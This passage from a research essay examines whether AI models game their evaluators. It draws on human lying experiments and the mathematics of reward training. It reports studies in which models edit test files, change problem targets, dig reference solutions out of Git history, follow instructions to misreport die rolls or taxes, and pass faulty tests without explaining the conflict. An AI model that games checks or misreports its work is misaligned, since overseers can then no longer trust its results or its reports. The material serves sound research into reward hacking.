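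Larger prizes hardly changed this. The difference between the best and worst payoff ranged from a few cents to $50, a 500-fold increase. Across all the studies, reports were 0.005 lower on the scale for each extra dollar. Within the 11 studies that varied the prize, reports were 0.003 higher for each extra dollar, so an extra $50 would add only 0.15.

Practice made little difference either. In some experiments, each person made up to 50 reports, which gave them plenty of chances to learn that nobody punished lying. Their reports averaged about 0.12 lower than those in one-off experiments and rose by only about 0.001 per round. No study directly compared one-off and repeated versions of the same game, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap. But the slow rise within the repeated games doesn't depend on that comparison, and it shows that subjects lied only slightly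 more over time even though they could see that lying paid.

Many of those who did lie reported less than the highest result. In almost every experiment with six possible results, subjects reported the second-highest more often than the one in six expected by chance.

### How much depends on the kind of lie

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed about 44,000 choices from 130 articles, covering four tasks that tempt people to lie: die rolls, coin tosses, sender–receiver games and matrix tasks. In sender–receiver games, one player knows which of two options pays the other player more and sends her a true or false message about it. If the receiver believes a false message, the sender earns more at her expense. In matrix tasks, subjects search grids for two numbers that add up to 10, then report how many grids they solved and collect payment for each.

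Gerlach and colleagues used the same scale as the die-roll analysis, and they also estimated how many people lied at all. The table gives values on that scale in per cent.

| Task | The lie | Standardized report | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | A false message to another player | 51% | 51% |
| Coin toss | Claiming the winning side | 31% | about 30% |
| Die roll | Claiming a higher number | 30% | 52% |
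| Matrix task | Claiming unsolved grids | 17% | 48% |

About half the subjects lied in each of the die-roll and matrix tasks. If every liar had claimed the maximum, the two percentages in each row would be equal. The difference between them implies that liars took somewhat more than half of the available gain with the die and about a third with the matrices. These fractions are rough, because the estimates come from different sets of experiments and the share of die-roll liars is an upper limit.

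The difference may arise because people want to appear honest. Anyone can roll a 6, but in 91 per cent of the matrix tasks no participant solved every grid, so a perfect score would look suspicious. Gerlach and colleagues found that people claimed less when few could honestly have earned the top reward. Some subjects may also have suspected that their performance was being secretly tracked, as it was in most matrix experiments. Others may have miscounted, which would make them look dishonest when they were not.

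Sender–receiver games produced a lot of lying, which is surprising because the lie has an identifiable victim. One possible reason is that the experimenter gives subjects an explicit choice between a true and a false message, whereas in the other tasks they have to notice for themselves that they could misreport. In 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a higher or lower prize, the higher prize increased lying only in sender–receiver games. Even there, a bigger increase in the prize did not predict a bigger increase in lying, so something other than the amount of money may have contributed.

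Publication bias makes all these figures uncertain, because researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished. Correcting for this statistically lowers the averages for dice and matrix tasks and raises the average for sender–receiver games. That widens the differences between tasks, so a single figure for human restraint seems even less useful.

### Whether money changes effort and judgment

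Money changes people's behavior in some experiments, despite the flat response to prizes in the die game. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that paid subjects nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. But it often helped in judgment tasks where trying harder produces better answers, and it tended to make people less generous.

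Most prizes in such experiments are small, so Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tried a very large one in *Cognitive Biases* (2023). They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong. Each student first worked on one type of problem without pay, then on another for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical student's monthly income.

One of the problems is to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive in breast cancer screening has cancer. One woman in 100 has cancer, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and test positive, and about 95 healthy women also test positive. The chance is therefore 8 in 103, or about 8 per cent. Most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is.

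Students spent about 40 per cent longer on the problems when $130 was at stake, but their performance hardly improved. Error rates stayed between 40 and 90 per cent. Of the six kinds of task, only the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, showed a clear improvement. The 68 researchers and students of experimental economics whom Enke and colleagues asked to predict the results had expected performance to improve by about a quarter between no pay and ordinary pay, and by another quarter between ordinary and very high pay.

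The students cared about the money, since they worked longer for it, but they did not know how to solve the problem, and a bonus could not teach them. Gaming a score can be a hard problem too. A forecaster who is willing to exploit a flaw in a scoring formula first has to spot it, and a larger prize may make her search longer without making her more likely to find it.

Lack of skill can't explain restraint in the die game, though, because anyone can report a 6. General indifference to money doesn't explain it well either. Enke and colleagues point out that high stakes often change people's behavior a lot in bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. With large sums, play moves closer to what economists predict for selfish players. People who bargain harder for a large sum evidently care about it, so those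 who decline to lie for $50 probably have some other reason.

### When payment displaces another motive

Pay can also weaken a motive that people already had. Students in Israel solved fewer questions on an intelligence test when each correct answer earned a tiny sum than when it earned nothing, although a larger sum improved their results. The tiny payment may have turned something they did willingly into badly paid work. Or the students may not have wanted to show that they would work for so little.

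Payment might displace honesty in the same way. A person who would report truthfully as a favour to a researcher might feel free to lie once the researcher pays according to the report. The die-roll data don't show whether this happens, because Abeler and colleagues excluded experiments in which the report didn't affect pay. Their results do show that once people are being paid, raising the prize from cents to $50 causes no appreciable further loss of honesty.

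### Being honest and being seen as honest

Many motives could explain the pattern of reports in the die-roll data. People may dislike lying in itself, worry about what others will think of them, or lie only as much as they believe others do. Abeler and colleagues turned these and other explanations into mathematical models, worked out where the models' predictions differed, and ran new experiments with about 1,600 students in Nottingham and Oxford.

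One experiment varied how suspicious a lie would look. Each subject drew a chip from an envelope of 50, put it back, wrote down whether it was marked £4 or £10, and was paid the amount she wrote down. For some subjects 5 of the chips were marked £10, and for others 30 were. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each group should have drawn £4. Only 80 people reported £4 in the group where £10 chips were rare, and 43 did in the group where they were common. If nobody claimed less than she drew, the share of low drawers who lied rose from 39 to 67 per cent.

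If people avoided lying only because it is unpleasant in itself, the share should have been about the same in both groups, because the lie was the same. But a claim of £10 is more believable when most chips are marked £10. Other motives, such as a dislike of earning less than everyone else, could also explain this result, so the team needed further tests.

In the next experiment, the team led two groups of subjects to hold different beliefs about how common lying was. The first group thought on average that 41 per cent of earlier participants had claimed £10, and the second thought 62 per cent had. In the first group, 55 per cent claimed £10 themselves, compared with 49 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. People did not seem to lie more because they thought others were lying. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 15 percentage points or more,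 so there could still be a small effect.

The last test changed whether anyone could discover the truth. Each subject was assigned a random number from 1 to 10 and earned that many pounds. Some drew a chip in private. For others, a computer drew and recorded the number, and the subjects took their own coins from an envelope and left without meeting the experimenter again. The experimenters could later compare the coins missing from each desk with the recorded draw, but did not know who had sat there. No one could face consequences, yet subjects claimed considerably less when the computer kept a record.

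Only two of the models the team tested fitted all the evidence, and in both, people want to be honest and also want to be seen as honest. A dislike of lying can't by itself explain why the record mattered, and a model based only on concern for appearances often predicts that people will cluster on the same report, which never happens in the die-roll data.

A simple version of one of these models shows how the two motives work together. A player earns as many points as the number she reports, from 1 to 6, and her satisfaction is

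report − 3 (if it is a lie) − θ × (share of liars among people making that report).

θ measures how much a person cares about looking honest, and it is spread evenly between 0 and 12 across people. When everyone chooses what suits them best, about 37 per cent of the people reporting a 6 are lying, as are 15 per cent of those reporting a 5.

Suppose a player rolls a 1. Claiming a 6 earns 5 extra points, but she loses 3 for lying and 0.37θ for looking like a liar. Claiming a 5 earns 4 extra points, but she loses 3 and 0.15θ. She does best to claim a 6 if θ is below about 4.5, a 5 if θ is between about 4.5 and 6.7, and a 1 if θ is higher. About 38 per cent of players who roll a 1 therefore claim a 6, 18 per cent claim a 5 and 44 per cent tell the truth. A player who rolls a 3 has no reason to lie, because the 3 points she would gain by claiming a 6 would only offset the 3 she would lose for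 lying.

The model's players take about 23 per cent of the available gain, almost exactly what people take in the data. This match is expected because Abeler and colleagues chose the model's numbers to fit the die-roll results. The model also predicts more lying when high draws are common, as in the chip experiment. For the group where £10 chips were common, it predicts that 16 per cent of people will report the low payoff, and 13 per cent did. It is less accurate when £10 chips are rare, predicting at least 68 per cent when the actual figure was 55 per cent.

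Under this model, it is also strange that people lie about as often for large prizes as for small ones. If every payoff were 500 times larger and people's aversion to lying stayed the same, everyone would claim a 6. People don't do this, so their aversion must grow roughly in line with the prize, as if lying for $50 were much worse than lying for 10 cents. The data don't show whether it keeps growing when the prize is $5,000.

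### Settling for good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as an alternative to the assumption that people choose the best of all their options. Someone selling a house, for example, can't compare every offer she might receive, so she sets a price she would be happy with, which Simon called an aspiration level, and accepts the first offer that reaches it. She raises the level if good offers come easily and lowers it if they are scarce.

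A person may leave a trick unused because she is satisficing or because she is honest, and these lead to different behavior when circumstances change. A satisficer stops looking for both tricks and honest improvements once she is content with her score. If her employer raises the target, she starts looking again and uses the first trick or honest improvement she finds. If a colleague shows her a trick that meets the target, she uses it. An honest person refuses the trick even when she is far below the target and someone has explained how it works.

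Satisficing explains little in the die game, because reporting a 6 takes no more searching than reporting a 5. A player might still feel that 5 is enough, which would fit the surplus of second-highest reports. But that wouldn't explain why it mattered a good deal to the subjects in Nottingham whether a computer had recorded the draw, since the record changes neither what a player can earn nor what she would be content with.

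There is some evidence that people cheat more when someone suggests how. In about one in five of the die-roll experiments, the experimenter suggested that subjects roll several times, although only the first roll counted. In the three studies that compared instructions with and without this suggestion, it raised reports by 0.168 on the scale from −1 to 1. Across all the studies, the difference was only 0.037. Some subjects may not have thought of rolling again and reporting the best result, as one would expect if they had never looked for a trick. Or they may have thought of it already, and the suggestion gave them an excuse. Abeler and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the data don't distinguish them.

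Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of liars was about 11 percentage points higher among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where many people complete experiments every day, than among students. One suggested explanation is that experienced participants already know they can misreport. That can't be the whole explanation, because these workers also sent more false messages in sender–receiver games, where the instructions present lying as an option to everyone.

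### The few who take everything

Repeated coin tosses help show whether a few people who cheat as much as they can account for the average report, because someone who claims to win every toss is very unlikely to be telling the truth. According to Abeler and colleagues, fewer than 1 in 20 participants made that claim. Even if all of them were lying, they would add less than 0.05 to the average report, so most of the lying must come from people who cheat some of the time.

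The result from 40 tosses probably understates how many people are willing to take the maximum. Someone who claims 40 wins in 40 tosses is obviously cheating, so a careful cheat would claim perhaps 30. If she reports only one outcome, she can claim the maximum without looking unusual. When a computer recorded the draws in Nottingham, about 60 per cent of those who lied took the full £10.

Even a small minority of cheats matters if the evaluator rewards only the best scores. Suppose 100 people each report the results of 20 coin tosses. Five people always claim to win, and the others are honest. An honest person has about a one in a million chance of winning all 20. A prize for the top five would go almost entirely to cheats, although the average number of reported wins would be only slightly higher than if everyone were honest.

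### Gaming that requires no lie

In the die game, the player knows how to cheat from the start, and she can't cheat without lying. Gaming outside the laboratory often differs in both respects. An employee may have to study a bonus scheme for weeks to find its weak point, and many never find it. People may therefore take even less of the available gain than they do with a die. But an employee who does find the weak point may be able to exploit it without lying, like the pupil who lists books she has not opened but never claims to have read them.

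People do seem to lie more when it is harder to establish that they lied. In some experiments, the subject silently predicts a random draw and then says whether she was right, so the prediction exists only in her head. The one study that compared this method with an ordinary report found claims 0.173 higher on the standardized scale. Abeler and colleagues caution that their design leaves subjects little room for doubt about whether they have lied, and that it may be easier in other settings to take more and still feel honest. People claimed less when the money came out of another subject's pay, with reports 0.095 lower in the studies that tested this.

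The premise holds in a narrower form. In experiments where a lie is obvious, easy and worth no more than about $50, people on average leave between about half and five-sixths of the gain untaken, depending on the task. Much of this restraint comes from not wanting to lie or to look like a liar, so flaws in the accountability experiments can't be the only reason people game less than they could. People may also settle for a good enough result when tricks are hard to find, but the lying experiments hardly test that. They also give no reason to expect the same restraint where gaming needs no lie, leaves no record and pays far more than $50.

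## How training finds and keeps what earns reward

People who don't game a score may never have looked for a way to do it, or may dislike deceiving. Neither reason is part of the procedure that trains a model on rewards, which uses only the model's responses and the scores they earn. This seems to support two of the argument's premises, that training reinforces whatever earns reward and that stronger optimization widens the gap between score and quality, but each premise holds only under certain conditions.

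### One update, step by step

The updates described earlier commonly follow a policy gradient, a rule for changing the model's settings to raise its average reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two solve it, one just prints the results needed to pass the tests, and five fail. The three that pass earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0.

The system first subtracts the average reward, 0.375, from each score. Passing programs get +0.625 and failing ones get −0.375. Researchers call this difference the advantage. For each attempt, the system then works out the gradient, which is the combination of small changes to the settings that would most increase the probability of that exact text. It multiplies the gradient by the advantage, averages the results over the eight attempts, and takes a small step:

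change in settings = step size × average of (advantage × gradient of ln(probability of the attempt)).

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The fake program has the same advantage as the two honest ones, so training reinforces it just as much. The rule requires no intention to game and would work equally well on a table of eight options and their probabilities.

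An attempt's advantage also depends on the other attempts' scores. If the fake program is the only one of the eight to pass, the average falls to 0.125 and its advantage rises to 0.875. The update therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing, even if several of the programs are fake.

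Rare tricks also grow slowly at first. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each of two responses, and the average push towards the response with the higher reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that response's current probability. When p is one in 1,000, the push is about 90 times weaker than when p is one in ten. A trick can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, because changing the settings to favour one text also affects similar texts.

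### The balance between reward and penalty

If these updates continued without limit, the best-paid response could crowd out all the others. With a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, training instead tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL,

where β is the weight of the penalty. The policy with the highest possible value has a simple form, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes as well established:

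new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this policy p*, rearranging shows that any policy's value equals β ln Z minus β times its KL divergence from p*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative, so p* has the highest value.

Suppose a gaming response starts at 0.1 per cent and earns 0.4 more reward than anything else the model might say.

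| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Final share of gaming responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 75% |
| 0.025 | 8.9 million | 99.99% |

Halving β squares the factor, so a modest change in the penalty can turn a rare response into the model's usual one. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, if the starting model gave it some chance. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero for any β.

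Suppose honest work also earns the extra 0.4, and one response in ten is an honest solution. The trick and the honest solution then grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 1 to 100. With β at 0.05, the trick ends up at about 1 per cent of responses instead of 75. To take over, a trick that the scorer misses must therefore also earn more than honest work or succeed where honest work usually fails.

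### Tricks that training never samples

The formula describes where perfect training would end, but a real training run can learn only from the responses it has sampled. With β at 0.025, the formula predicts that a trick starting at one in ten million responses would grow to 47 per cent of them. But in 100,000 sampled responses, that trick has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing at all, while one that starts at one in 1,000 would appear about 100 times. Sampling about that many responses is realistic for a research experiment, since *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs that averaged about 59,000 responses each.

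The claim that training exploits any regularity in the reward therefore has to be narrowed to those the model exploits in its samples and gets rewarded for exploiting. How much this limit protects against gaming depends on the starting model, because a behavior that is very rare in one model may be common in another.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for instance, 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model received one file with the problem and another with the test, and it could rewrite both. It could therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target to one it could reach, or changing the test so that it always passed. Training rewarded passing the test and following a format, while the researchers separately checked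 whether the model had solved the original problem.

Six of the eight models trained this way never learned to cheat and got better at the game instead, although cheating required only a small edit to a file. The other two, both from the Qwen family, did learn to cheat, and one of them, with 3 billion parameters, ended up cheating on about 60 per cent of problems, always by changing the target.

The team then took the models that had not cheated and first trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The models still almost never cheated after this step, but the examples had made cheating common enough for reward training to find. Once reward training began, the cheating rates of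 Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80 and 90 per cent. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 per cent of problems when it always chose its most likely text and on 85 per cent when it sampled at random, almost entirely by changing the test.

Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, saw the same examples and hardly ever cheated. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may explain this, but they did not test it. In three smaller models, they varied the share of cheats in the examples while keeping the total at 2,000. Cheating began later when 5 per cent of the examples were cheats than when 10 or 20 per cent were. In two of the models, the rate of cheating also levelled off lower, but in the third it reached about 80 per cent whatever the share.

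Gaming was extensive in the heavily affected models and made their work worse. As their test scores rose, they solved fewer of the original problems. Some had stopped improving before they started cheating, and others gave up correct solutions they had already been finding.

Although the game is small and the cheat unusually easy, Khalifa and colleagues point out that several reports from 2025 document the same kind of tampering in developers' own training systems. Agents that work in a whole software project can also come across more ways to cheat. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that a coding agent in training searched the project's Git history, the record of past changes to the code, and found the reference solution there.

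### How soon a trick takes over

How often a model already uses a trick before training is a poor guide to when the trick will dominate. Deng and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half the responses hacked. A model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that had hardly hacked at all.

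Hacking began earlier when more responses were sampled for each problem, as one would expect if the delay comes mainly from waiting for a hack to appear. A trick with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one response has about a 15 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16 responses and a 47 per cent chance in 64. Hacking was also worse when training moved from easy problems to hard ones.

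Chance also had a large effect on when hacking began. The researchers repeated the same training setup and used five runs to predict the typical onset in five others, with an average error of 24 per cent. A simulator fitted to runs of the smaller model predicted onset in the larger one more accurately, with an error of 11 per cent. A training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that another run with the same settings will have none.

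### Quality that rises and then falls

The third premise concerns how the quality of responses changes as training optimizes the score more strongly. Measuring this is expensive because it requires judging the true quality of a very large number of responses. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its comparisons of pairs of responses to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

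The small models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This is overoptimization, which means pushing the proxy past the point where the quality it stands for stops rising or falls. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: quality gain = d × (a − b × d)

reward training: quality gain = d × (a − b × ln d).

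Here a describes the early improvement and b describes how quickly the proxy loses its value, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times as many nats. The reward-training curve falls more gently after its peak, returning to the starting quality at about 7.4 times as many nats. Between the peak and the return to starting quality, the developer has optimized too far, but the model is still better than it was at the start.

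Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, then checked it with 60,000, and the prediction held. They also found that b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell. In reward training, a stayed about the same for every size, so a larger reward model made little difference to the early gains and mostly delayed the decline in quality.

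The gold model made the study possible, but it is also the study's main weakness. Its choices can differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out that mismatch. If the small reward models share its blind spots, the gold score will also understate the damage. The team used language models from the GPT-3 family and did not think they were capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. The curves are good evidence that a learned reward can fail under optimization pressure, but a developer in 2026 can't use them to determine how many nats are safe.

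### How far the data allow a model to move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They start from two limits. First, if quality is normally distributed, a policy that moves K nats can improve average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest. The best of 2M random responses is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, so no training method can gain more than that from the comparisons.

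The smaller limit applies, so moving much further than about ln M nats gains nothing and risks overoptimization. (Strictly, M should count only the comparisons relevant to a given request.) Because logarithms grow very slowly, even a thousandfold increase in data, from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million, only roughly doubles the safe distance and raises the best possible gain by about 41 per cent.

To test this, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 responses per request and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and M explained 57 per cent. The first two are almost impossible to tell apart at that size, but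 the square root fitted better for the larger reward models when the comparisons contained no errors.

The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula, and advice about when to stop is less certain than either. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer doesn't have, and the peak's height is a less reliable guide to how many nats it took to get there. They also selected or reweighted responses from the starting model instead of training a policy, so none of their tests involved a model that changes step by step and begins to produce new kinds of response.

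### Proxies that can be gamed in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a developer can rarely avoid all this by choosing a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy but lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

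That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and kitchen 90 per cent of the time and does nothing otherwise. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true value. Another policy cleans the attic and bedroom half the time, does nothing otherwise, and averages 1 on both measures. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy but lowers the true value.

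Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. In any problem with finitely many states and actions where policies can be random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward rates all policies equally. This remains true when considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but language models choose their words with adjustable probabilities, so their possible policies don't form a finite set.

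The theorem proves only that a bad switch exists, and training may never make it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built thousands of small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid, and blended the true reward with a random one to make proxies of varying accuracy. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased.

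Their explanation is geometric and resembles Neth's example of limited resources, where quality fell once the optimizer had to give up one valuable thing to get more of another.

A hypothetical writer has ten hours and starts with one hour on research, one on presentation and eight idle. The quality of her work equals her presentation hours plus twice her research hours, while her score equals her research hours plus twice her presentation hours. The fastest way to raise the score is to add two hours of presentation for each hour of research. If she does this until the idle time runs out, she spends about 6.3 hours on presentation and 3.7 on research, and quality rises from 3 to 13.7. After that, she can raise the score only by swapping research for presentation. When she has given up all her research, the score reaches its maximum of 20, but quality has dropped to 10.

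If presentation also mattered more than research to quality, the same swap of research for presentation would have raised both the proxy and quality. This is why quality starts to fall less often when the proxy is close to the true reward. In a larger problem, the optimizer reaches one limit after another, and quality can start to fall at each one. More optimization pressure therefore makes a fall more likely but not inevitable.

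The 19.3 per cent figure doesn't carry over to language models, because nobody designed the random proxies to measure anything, and the optimizer had complete knowledge of each problem, so it never missed a way to score higher through lack of sampling. But the result does show that the third premise needs weakening in one respect, because quality often keeps rising throughout strong optimization of an imperfect proxy.

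### How far the remedies help

A KL penalty limits how far training can move the model, but it doesn't distinguish tricks from honest improvements. With β at 0.1, the trick in the earlier example stopped at 5 per cent. An honest improvement that started equally rare and earned the same extra reward would stop there too. Gao and colleagues tried several penalties and found that quality depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training sooner. At a given distance, a penalty led to a higher proxy score with no measurable gain in quality. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

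Stopping training early can prevent true reward from falling if the developer knows how accurate the proxy is. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops training once further changes in behaviour earn too little extra score. The worse the proxy could be, the sooner the rule stops training. In their experiments it prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. It gave up this reward because it has to stop when any true reward that the proxy might stand for could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

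Deng and colleagues found a way to delay the point when training has to stop. They used their simulator to compare different orders of the same training problems, then trained models on the orders that did best in simulation. These runs went 96.6 per cent longer before hacking took over, and the models solved more problems honestly. The method requires some earlier runs in which a detector recognized hacking.

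Improving the reward addresses the cause more directly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models helped, and so did more comparisons once there were at least about 2,000. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if a and b stayed the same in every round, splitting the same total movement into k such rounds would add b × d × ln k to the final quality. They didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

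When the reward comes from a program's tests, developers can penalise cheating that they detect. *hacktrace* (2026) compares a penalty based on a detector trained on the model's behaviour with one based on the model's own reports. On problems with correct tests, cheats made up 0.1 per cent of passing solutions under the first penalty and 1.6 per cent under the second. When training also included problems with conflicting tests, the share was near 1 per cent under both. These rates are low, but comparing the two penalties doesn't show how much cheating either one removed.

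When training penalizes detected cheats, a cheat that the detector misses still earns full reward, so training can favour cheats that are harder to recognize. Deng and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to predict hacking before a run instead of punishing it during the run.

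## Whether trained models hold back from gaming

The argument's fourth premise is that trained models lack the restraint people have. Researchers can test this without settling whether models have feelings about honesty. If a model doesn't use a trick that is obvious, would raise its score and carries no penalty, it has a disposition that works like an intrinsic motive.

A model's reluctance to game its evaluators could come from human writing, which often condemns cheating, or from safety training, which rewards honest answers and discourages harmful ones. Either way, later reward training adjusts the same parameters that produce this reluctance, which makes it unlike honesty in people. A die player's dislike of lying counts against every lie she considers, and it hardly weakened over 50 rounds. A model's reluctance makes it less likely to try a trick, but if it does try one and the scorer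 misses it, the training update weakens the reluctance. A finished model may therefore show restraint that further training would remove.

### Requests to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gave people and models the same instructions in a die game. First, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them, earning the writer one cent per point. Some writers asked for honest reports, some for a little cheating and some for as much money as possible. Another 975 people acted as agents. They saw the rolls and could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, received the same instructions.

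According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary of the study, people complied with 42 per cent of requests for full cheating and GPT-4 with 93 per cent. In a later run with four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. When asked to report honestly, both people and GPT-4 did so more than 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4 therefore showed no tendency to inflate reports unprompted, but it seldom resisted instructions to do so.

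Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a tax game. People earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. When the writer wanted to declare nothing, 26 per cent of human agents declared none of the income, 39 per cent declared part of it and 35 per cent declared all of it. GPT-4 declared none of it in 61 per cent of its reports, part of it in 4 per cent and all of it in 35 per cent. GPT-4 was therefore fully honest as often as people were, but 94 per cent of its dishonest reports cheated as much as possible, compared with 40 per cent of the human agents who cheated.

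The team also tested whether three warnings would reduce cheating: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. Each appeared either in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the writer's request. In the die game, GPT-4 mostly reported honestly under all six versions. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. That version also worked best in the tax game, though other reminders in the same position produced mostly honest reports from every model except Llama.

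These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The study also measures whether agents obey a dishonest principal (the person who instructs them), not whether they game an evaluator. An agent who reports ten sixes on request is doing what the principal asked. A model's obedience to such requests therefore doesn't show whether it would game its own evaluator.

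### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested something closer to gaming. They gave models 20 programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but the faulty test required it to reject a palindrome that contained both. They told the model to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the test file or if its program passed the faulty test.

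Five models attempted every task six times, under different prompts. Ozer and Nti later added two more, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which were not in their preregistered plan. They had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, judge whether each cheating model had clearly explained the conflict in its final report. GPT-5.6 also judged its own attempts, without seeing which model had made them.

| Model | Attempts that cheated | Cheating attempts with a clear explanation |
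|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models did not use an easy trick in any of their 240 attempts, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of them. Trained models therefore don't all lack restraint. But the other five models cheated in most of their attempts at the same tasks, so nobody can assume that a given model will hold back.

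Some prompts mentioned repeated failure or threatened the model with shutdown, and some stated that a human auditor would review every change. Pressure seemed to increase cheating and the auditor seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several hypotheses at once. In an unplanned analysis, the three cheating models from the original plan cheated in 86 per cent of attempts after repeated failure and criticism, compared with 68 per cent without pressure. The shutdown threat made no difference.

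Some methods of cheating damaged the work more than others. A model that edits the test can leave its program correct, as Qwen may have done in 18 attempts. In one task, Gemini wrote a correct search program and added a line that returned the wrong answer for the exact input in the faulty test. GPT-5.6 sometimes dropped a rule that the specification required, which could make the program wrong for many inputs. The table counts all of these equally as cheating.

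### Stated refusals and actual conduct

Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti asked each model about shortcuts in 200 imagined dilemmas. A typical shortcut was to mark a failing test as skipped to make the results look clean. The model answered as itself in half the dilemmas, and in the other half the researchers told it to assume human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation.

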